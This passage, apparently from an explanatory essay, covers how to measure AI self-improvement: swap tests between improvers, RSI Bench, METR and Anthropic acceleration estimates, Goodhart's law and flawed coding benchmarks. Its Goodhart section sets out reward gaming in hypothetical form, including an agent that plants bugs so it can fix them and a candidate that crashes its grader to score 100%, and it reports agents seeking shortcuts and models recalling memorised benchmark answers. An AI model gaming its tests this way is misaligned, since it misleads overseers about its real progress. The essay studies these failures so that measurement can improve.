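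Judging an improver separately from the program it improves is harder when they are the same program, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where each coding agent rewrites its own code. Two versions of the agent can still be compared fairly if each edits a copy of the same third codebase instead of its own.

The choice of starting agent can change which improver looks better. Suppose the earlier improver raises the original agent's score by 6 points and the current agent's by 1, while the later improver raises them by 4 and 3. The improvers tie on average, but if the loop continues from the current agent, it should use the later improver, which adds more points there. To claim that the improver has got better in general, the tester needs to average over several starting agents and should choose them before seeing any results.

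### Comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one

Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. Zhang and colleagues ran this control on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The comparison tests whether letting the system edit its improver helps over a full run. If the edits had no effect on later gains, the two kinds of run would do equally well on average, so a reliable difference shows that the edits mattered.

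If the evolving run beats the frozen run, that does not show that the final improver beats the original. Suppose an edit in round 2 makes the improver more effective, and it finds a fix worth 15 points. An edit in round 6 then makes the improver worse than the original. The evolving run may still finish ahead because of the early fix, and an agent that took this as evidence for its current improver would keep the worse one. The frozen run can't expose the problem, because by round 6 its improver is working on a different agent. A swap test starting from the round-6 agent would expose it.

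Conversely, a later improver may be excellent, but if the loop adopts it shortly before the evolving run ends, the run will have little time to benefit from it.

### What swap tests have found

Zelikman and colleagues ran an early swap test on the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which they introduced in 2023. Its improver is a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the best one it finds. STOP also applies the improver to its own code. The researchers compared the original and rewritten improvers on the same tasks, with the same initial solutions and matched budgets. Rewriting helped with GPT-4 but not with weaker models.

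This is good evidence that a system does not become better at improving itself just by having access to its own code. The model must also be capable enough to rewrite that code well. In STOP the model's weights stay fixed, so even the successful runs improved only the program that calls the model.

Chen and colleagues report a clearer result from a more recent system, MetaRSI. They made two copies of one released system and let the original improver work on one and an updated improver on the other. With equal budgets and sealed data, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The update therefore increased the improver's contribution by 2.3 points, but this was measured on only one starting system and does not show that a second update would bring as much.

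A difference of that size can be hard to confirm because every observation in a swap test requires a complete improvement run. If the gains from repeated runs of one improver had a standard deviation of 3 points, each improver would need 22 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 points, based on the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use for benchmark runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each would need six.

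AIDE², the research agent from the eight-day run discussed earlier, was also part of a comparison of improvers that Srikanth and colleagues call an ignition test. The two sides finished at 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers rightly describe the result as inconclusive, since a near tie can mean that the two improvers are equally good or that the test was too small to separate them.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

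A swap test checks an improver after the fact, but a search has to decide which agent to build on next. The Darwin Gödel Machine favors agents with high benchmark scores. Wenyi Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is often the wrong choice, because an agent's score can poorly predict how good its successors will be. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its successors instead.

The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's "clade metaproductivity" measures how well its descendants perform, and the search estimates it by pooling the results of every agent in the branch. Suppose agent P solves 50% of its tasks and its descendants solve 47%, 49% and 50%. Agent Q solves 40%, but its descendants solve 48%, 54% and 58%. A search guided by each agent's own score will keep returning to P, while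 one guided by descendants' scores will move to Q's branch.

This requires less extra testing than a series of swap tests, because the search has to test the descendants anyway. It also counts changes that an ordinary score misses, such as a clean rewrite of the code that brings no immediate gain but makes later edits easier.

But the measure does not separate a good improver from an agent that is easy to improve. Q's descendants may do well because Q chooses good changes, or because Q began with one obvious fault that any improver would have fixed. Some of their success may also come from the descendants' own changes to the improver. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the measure as related to a swap test, not as a replacement for one. The distinction matters if the agent concludes from its descendants' scores that its way of making changes has improved, but it hardly matters for choosing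 where to search next, since a promising branch is worth exploring whatever the reason.

New agents are also hard to judge. An agent without descendants has only its own score as a record, and the record of an agent with two or three could be due to luck. The search therefore has to use some of its budget on branches with few results so far.

### How often researchers check

Most claims that an agent has become better at improving itself rest on weaker evidence than a swap test. Chen and colleagues tallied the evidence available in the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 54 (60%) tested the final system on tasks that were not used for selection. Only 20 (22%) audited two or more complete reruns of the loop, so in most of the studies the result could have come from one lucky run.

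In 26 of the studies, the researchers claimed that the improver itself had got better. They supported the claim in these ways:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers from an identical start, with matched budgets | 4 |
| The same, but without stating that the budgets matched | 3 |
| Evolving improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as freezing the judge | 9 |
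| None | 3 |

The top row contains four studies, including STOP and MetaRSI. In the third, researchers had a model optimize workflows for the same tasks before and after a round of training. In the fourth, an original updater and a trained one each revised the same skill, starting from the same findings.

The new process won in 22 of the 23 studies that made any comparison, and the result in the other, STOP, was mixed. This doesn't show that attempts to build better improvers nearly always succeed, because the table includes only studies that claim a better improver, and researchers whose new improver is no better have little reason to claim that it is. The table omits AIDE², whose test was inconclusive.

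The census's weaknesses affect some of these numbers more than others. An AI assistant proposed the codes for every study. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 codes, and a third reader sided with the person on 174 of them. Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and recoded the affected items, but nobody checked most of the remaining codes individually.

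Of the 22 studies in the checked sample that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 45% used fresh tasks and 14% used audited reruns. The 60% figure for fresh tasks is therefore probably too high. The difference for reruns could easily be due to chance in so small a sample, but audited reruns are uncommon in both counts.

The count of swap tests is more dependable because a person independently coded every study that claimed a better improver, but that person's codes for the type of comparison matched the assisted codes only 81% of the time. Half of the 16 disagreements were about whether a paper stated that the budgets matched, which often depends on a single sentence in an appendix. The count also covers only 26 claims, so the 95% interval for the share with a matched swap test is wide, from 6% to 34%.

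The census also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and most of them appeared in 2026. It records what researchers reported, so it counts a control as missing if they ran it but left it out of the paper. To check work outside this group, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known studies of self-improvement. Eight claimed to have produced a better improver, and only STOP compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point.

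### A benchmark for the work of improving AI

A swap test compares improvers from one system, but it does not measure how close current agents are to improving the language models they run on, which is what AI companies usually mean by recursive self-improvement. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark that tests this kind of work. About 60 researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to designing model architectures and building better evaluators.

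Each task gives the agent a working baseline, the code, data and models behind it, and a script for checking its progress. The agent can experiment as it likes for up to 12 hours' worth of computing on an H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. When it stops or runs out of time, the graders copy its submission into a clean environment and score it on a hidden test. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

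score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems. An agent that reaches 74% has gained 63 of a possible 89 points, or 71%, so its score is 71. A submission that performs below the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100, and an invalid one gets zero.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, averaged 29.7 over three attempts at each task, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4. No model averaged more than 6.2 on tasks about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Yi and Gosai attribute many failures to behavior as well as skill. Agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

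These scores measure how well an agent can improve a given piece of AI research in a short time. All the models start from the same baselines and have the same limits, so the scores don't depend on how easy each agent is to improve. If GPT-6.2 Astra scores 29.7 and GPT-6 Astra 24.9, the newer model is probably the better researcher on these tasks. That 4.8-point lead is not certain, though. If two models' scores on a task typically differed by 20 points in either direction, the standard error of the average difference over 45 tasks would be about 3 points.

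RSI Bench does not test whether a model's work makes its own successor better. The agents improve baselines that other people supplied, and nobody puts the improvements into the agent and asks it to try again. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra improved its successor. OpenAI built the newer model with its own staff, tools and computing power, and the score doesn't measure how much of the work GPT-6 Astra did.

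The best possible result on a task is a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss, which may be out of reach for anyone. An agent with a score of 30 could already have beaten every human researcher on that task, so the score of 29.7 doesn't mean that agents are 30% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

Yi and Gosai hypothesize that recursive self-improvement would at least require an agent to be proficient at tasks like these, and so conclude that it has not arrived. Their hypothesis is reasonable for an AI that does the research alone, but less convincing for a company where people choose the direction and agents do much of the work. Agents that are mediocre on their own could still speed up the people directing them.

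### Can a whole company tell?

Some AI companies now study this speedup in their own research. The self-improving system here consists of people, models, computers and procedures, and each new model helps build the next. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

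Anthropic had its own models rate its AI research and development work to estimate the share that Claude led. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this share was 26% in August. Anthropic put the February share at under 1%. Claude did this work under human supervision.

Two months later, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

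The two estimates answer different questions:

| | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much of the research does Claude lead? | How much faster are the models improving? |
| Method | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Benchmark scores, data on computing power, staff and AI use, and interviews |
| Result | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 |
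| Main uncertainty | What counts as leading, and whether the models rate Claude fairly | A pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised METR |

Claude's share of the work cannot be converted directly into a speedup. If its 26% took people no time and everything else stayed the same, the research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude led mainly projects that nobody would otherwise have done, or if people spent much time checking its work. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with METR's but does not confirm it.

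Anthropic's models may favor Claude's work when they rate it, and the rise since February would be exaggerated if that bias grew over the same months. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same projects from each month without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such measures.

METR's main public estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other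 companies do.

The result also depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading no longer fits when recent internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A benchmark index is a limited measure of acceleration. Many of the tests are close to saturation, and all of them use well-specified tasks. METR considers their connection to wider real-world ability uncertain.

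### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company may improve faster for reasons other than its AI. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

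Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Even people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret it in several ways. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some reason to trust its conclusion. However, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

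The difficulty is the same as in a self-improvement loop. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic began using newer models, but its body of knowledge and tools also grew, and the company changed in many other ways. A swap test would randomly assign some research teams the current Claude and others last year's version, give them the same projects and computing budget, and compare what they produced. A company competing with its rivals is unlikely to keep some of its teams on an older model for long, but even a few dozen small projects would separate the model's effect on that kind of work from the effect of everything else.

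In place of such a test, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve by more than the total. When each source supplies half of normal progress, for example, doubling the total takes a threefold increase in progress on methods. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
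2. Better methods come from researchers' labor and from compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute for experiments does not speed up, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace requires still more labor. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.
4. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times.

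The calculation shows why a large speedup for individual researchers may produce only a modest one for the company. It is weaker as evidence that the tenfold speedup is real, because every step has adjustable assumptions, and Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible. The agreement with the staff's estimate would be stronger evidence if someone had measured that speedup, since people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

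Bot Mutiny's summary also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic see early signs that it is starting to. This fits the low pre-training scores on RSI Bench. The two studies can both be right, even though they seem to disagree about whether AI is improving itself, because agents can make research go about twice as fast while still being far from running it alone.

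### Near a threshold, and beyond it

Small differences in these estimates can have large consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speedup from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

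The margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but only the private version conveyed this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The acceleration could compound if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, though Anthropic redacted the details of its bottleneck analysis.

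A doubled pace is consistent with this forecast but does not demonstrate it, because progress may have sped up once and then stayed at the new rate. If the gains were compounding, the speedup itself would keep growing, for instance from 2 to 3 and then to 5. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is so wide that a good deal of change could go undetected. If next year's estimate were 2.5 with a similar interval, the speedup might have grown by half or not at all.

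## What is lost when only measurable progress counts?

A self-improvement loop keeps the rewrites that raise a score. The score stands in for something people want, such as working software or sound research, but an agent can raise the score without improving the software or research. Two causes are biased judges and overfitting to a fixed test. Even with fresh tasks and a fair grader, an agent can get better at everything its test covers while getting worse at the rest of its job.

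### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The better-known version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

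Any loop that uses an imperfect measure is subject to regressional Goodhart, which includes the winner's curse. Suppose an agent's rewrites change its true success rate by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is 2²/(2² + 3²), or 31%, of the measured gain. A rewrite that scores 6 points higher then improves the true success rate by only 1.8 points on average, though it may still be the best rewrite available.

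In extremal Goodhart, a pattern that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. An agent's records may show that it succeeds more often when it reads 20 files before editing than when it reads five. If an improvement loop keeps selecting versions that read more, it may end up with one that reads 400 files and has no room left in its context window for the bug report.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it a good sign. An agent's successful runs may end with long reports because it has more to explain when it has understood the bug. If it then tells itself to write long reports, it will write more without improving its fixes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a model trained to predict answer quality comes to reward length because informative answers tend to be long.

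Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a different goal. Suppose a company keeps whichever version of its agent fixes the most bugs per week. An improver that maximizes this count could have the agent leave small bugs in its code and fix them later. Manheim and Garrabrant call this response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The company will also keep a rewrite that happens to produce more bugs and more fixes, even if the improver didn't plan it.

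An audit on fresh tasks corrects for lucky errors, but if it also counts fixes, it won't expose an agent that creates bugs so that it can fix them. It also doesn't show whether pursuing the measure has become harmful or merely useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that which of these happens depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose 999 of 1,000 candidates do honest work and score between 40% and 60%, while the other does no work but crashes the grader in a way that records 100%. A loop that tests ten candidates will probably miss the one that crashes the grader, but a loop that tests all 1,000 is certain to promote it.

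### Effort that the score does not reward

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a related problem, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If work on one task leaves less time or attention for another, paying more for results on the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may put less effort into whatever the tests omit. When important work is hard to measure, the employer may do better with weak incentives or a fixed salary.

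In a small version of the model, a coding agent has ten hours. It spends m hours making tests pass, which its score measures, and u hours keeping the code easy to maintain, which nobody measures. The score is √m and the total value is √m + √u, so each extra hour on either kind of work adds less value than the one before.

| Hours on tests | Hours on maintainability | Score | Total value | Change in score | Change in value |
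|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | | |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 | +10% | −0.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 | +26% | −5% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | +34% | −11% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | +41% | −29% |

An agent that switches from an even split to doing only measured work raises its score by 41% but lowers the total value by 29%. Nearly two thirds of that loss comes from giving up the last hour of maintainability work, so an agent that always reserved one hour for it would avoid most of the loss.

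Measuring a neglected task can bring real gains at first, even if pursuing the same measure does harm later. An agent that spends only two hours on tests can raise both its score and its total value by moving three more hours to them.

An agent doesn't get tired or draw a salary, but it has a limited budget for each task, and its loop can try only a limited number of rewrites. In one respect the agent's position is worse than the employee's, because a programmer on a fixed salary may tidy the code out of pride, while a loop that compares only scores will drop a tidier rewrite unless it also raises the score.

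### Where scores and goals have come apart

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine, was for a time the standard measure of progress in coding. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

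OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a function name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix with another name fails. Others check for features the description leaves out. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, a perfect agent would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

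The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the tasks, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes from memory. While solving one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

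This conclusion applies more to new models than to new scaffolds. All versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine in the main experiment ran on the same model, with the same memorized fixes, so new training data cannot explain the rise from 20% to 50%. A scaffold that makes several attempts may still give the model more chances to produce a memorized answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, an agent that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some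 of the tests accept incomplete fixes.

Code that passes sound tests may still be rejected by maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the results to allow for their strictness. After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The average score was 24 points higher by the tests than by the maintainers' decisions.

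Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were only badly written. METR does not take the result as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because they had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that tries to measure what those maintainers cared about. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They graded solutions on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. A solution gets zero if it fails any essential criterion. Otherwise its score depends on how well it meets a weighted list of requirements, some of which the agent has to infer. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one function and a similar function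 has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, the highest result when the benchmark came out in October, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The harder tasks also separated models that had scored similarly before. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, was 4.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the previous version and 21.6 points behind on the new one.

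Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above Claude Fable 5.1's 91.4%, but only 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Either the older tests had become too easy to show the difference, or SWE-2's abilities were closer to what those tests cover. An agent that used only the older tests could conclude that it had caught up with a much stronger one.

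### More code and little more software

An agent that works in a company might measure its progress by how much it produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined this kind of measure with data on more than 100,000 software developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

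| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. Measured by lines of code, the improvement would have been more than 1,600%. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces also grew, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not.

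Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and their estimates imply that AI-written code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, of 0.25. As a rough illustration, if code and human effort count equally and human effort stays fixed, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

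Releases are also an imperfect measure of value. The study does not directly measure software quality, and it leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. It is also observational, although it found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they adopted the tools. A self-improving agent that doubled its commits should check whether any later results have changed too.

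### Work that has no test

For some work, such as choosing a research project, even experts cannot write down what a good result would be. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

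With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the best model's 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. Some of that margin may be luck, since 60% was the highest of several results, and the score below chance may also be luck. The shortfall from the human estimate is harder to attribute to luck. The rerun gives no sign that newer models are closing that gap, although models improved greatly on tasks with tests over the same months.

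Models can also write proposals that look better than they are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models propose research using only papers available in 2025, then compared over 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. In blinded expert reviews, the proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts gave their lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which weakens the concern that a benchmark rewarding agreement with later papers would penalize brilliant ideas that nobody else had. However, the experts were only predicting success, and most of the proposals have not been carried out.

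*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when a line of work had clearly failed. Salvaggio argues that training on problems with checkable answers explains much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, and that this progress need not extend to the judgment that research requires.

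Even a nearly perfect check can miss something. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solved problem is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

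A proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but it doesn't measure whether the proof teaches anyone anything or opens a new field. An agent that improves itself by counting proved theorems could drift toward long proofs that no one can follow. Even if the medalists are right, such proofs have some value, because other people can rely on the theorem and may later find a simpler explanation. A loop could also test for some understanding by giving a fresh agent a summary of the proof's main idea and checking whether it can solve a related problem. This test would still be a proxy, but probably a closer one than the number of theorems proved.

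### Can an agent rise above its test?

Iacob and colleagues at Cambridge, who developed the Red Queen Gödel Machine, argued in July 2026 that a self-improving agent can become only as good as the test that scores it. The improvement loop keeps only candidates that score higher, so it can't choose between them once they all get full marks. This happened when the researchers' fixed reviewer accepted every paper.

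The argument is correct about selection, but the test does not have to be as capable as the agent. A stopwatch can time the fastest runner, and a program can check a proof it could never find. A test reaches its limit when it can no longer separate better work from worse. An agent will soon fix every bug in a set of 100 easy ones, but a measure of how fast its programs run may remain useful for years.

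An agent can also improve at things its test doesn't measure. For example, the agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench also scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot. This happens when the same change helps with both kinds of work. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the coding agent and its reviewer shared, so an edit made for one could easily help the other. An agent needs a second test to detect such gains.

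The Red Queen Gödel Machine raises the limit by replacing its judge during the run. But Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that choosing each new judge by its accuracy on fixed examples ties the judge to what those examples can measure. They suggest adding richer goals and keeping the examples only as a safeguard against drift. They say it is still an open question how far that can go.

### What measurement has achieved

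The failures of SWE-bench Verified do not show that agents would have improved more without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on the benchmark than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and METR's maintainers also approved far more of its patches. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from better code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure. Test scores appeared to rise 9.6 points per year faster than the maintainers' approval rate, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

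Researchers can also replace a measure that is no longer useful, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. But a new test takes time to build and may not stay useful for long. Each task in FrontierCode 2.0 took its developer at least a full working week, and SWE-bench Pro went from hard to nearly saturated in eight months. As with a change of judge, the agent also has to rescore its earlier versions on the new test.

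The best reply to critics of measurement is that some measured gains carry over to other settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to raise scores on several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

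The strongest methods also reduced the misbehavior on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for and in audits that used longer conversations, which suggests that the agents had not just learned to satisfy the benchmarks they optimized for. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. They also outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

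This is good evidence that optimizing a measure can bring improvement beyond it. It is less clear how far that improvement extends, because every check concerned a failure that someone had already defined and learned to detect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusion to such well-characterized failures. *TASTE*, which appeared in the same month and concerns the same field, instead tests whether models can recognize which safety research is worth doing. Agents that reduce a known failure well may still be poor at noticing one that has no benchmark yet.

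### Partial remedies

Suppose a coding agent modifies itself and, as a result, copies blocks of code instead of reusing existing functions. Its programs pass more tests, but people find them harder and harder to maintain. Several methods can catch this problem, and they differ in the resources they require and in how much someone has to foresee.

One option is to add a measure, such as the amount of duplicated code. Even a rough second measure can help a lot. If the score in the ten-hour example also gave half credit for maintainability (√m + ½√u), the agent would score highest by spending eight hours on tests and two on maintainability. The total value would then be 5% below that of the even split, instead of 29%. A duplication measure works only if someone thinks of it in advance and the agent does not learn to disguise its copies. More measures also make the agent's job harder. Lambert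 (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects agents to do well at optimizing single metrics but considers balancing many of them a very different skill.

A loop can instead limit regressions by promoting a candidate only if the main score rises and no other measure worsens by more than a set margin. This prevents a large gain in passing tests from offsetting a large increase in duplication, as it could in a combined score. But a loop with many limits will reject good candidates by chance. With ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 40% of harmless candidates will fail at least one. Wider margins reduce the false alarms but let small losses build up, so the loop should compare each candidate with the original agent as well as with the incumbent.

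Both methods miss problems that nobody has listed. A person who reads a random sample of the agent's work may notice the copied code without having looked for it. As in METR's study, reviewers should not know who wrote what, and the sample should include good human work, because reviewers reject some of that too. Human review is too slow and imprecise to judge every rewrite. If reviewers read 100 patches from each of two versions and approve about half, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that approval has stayed the same while the test score has risen by 30 points. But if the loop also uses the reviewers' approval to choose its rewrites, the agent may learn to write patches that merely look good.

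Results from real use come closest to the goal. Maintainers can record how long later changes take and how often they have to undo the agent's work. But these results may take months, and their cause may remain unclear. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether people ignored the new apps because the apps were bad or because nobody had found them. Assigning some projects at random to the old version of the agent would make the comparison fairer. Outcomes can also become bad targets, since an agent can reduce how often people undo its work by making only trivial changes.

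The agent can run automatic checks on every candidate, but it may get human reviews only every few weeks and outcomes from real use even less often. By the time people complain about the copied code, the agent may have built dozens of rewrites on the one that introduced it. The agent should keep its old versions and the reason for each promotion so it can go back and try a different path.
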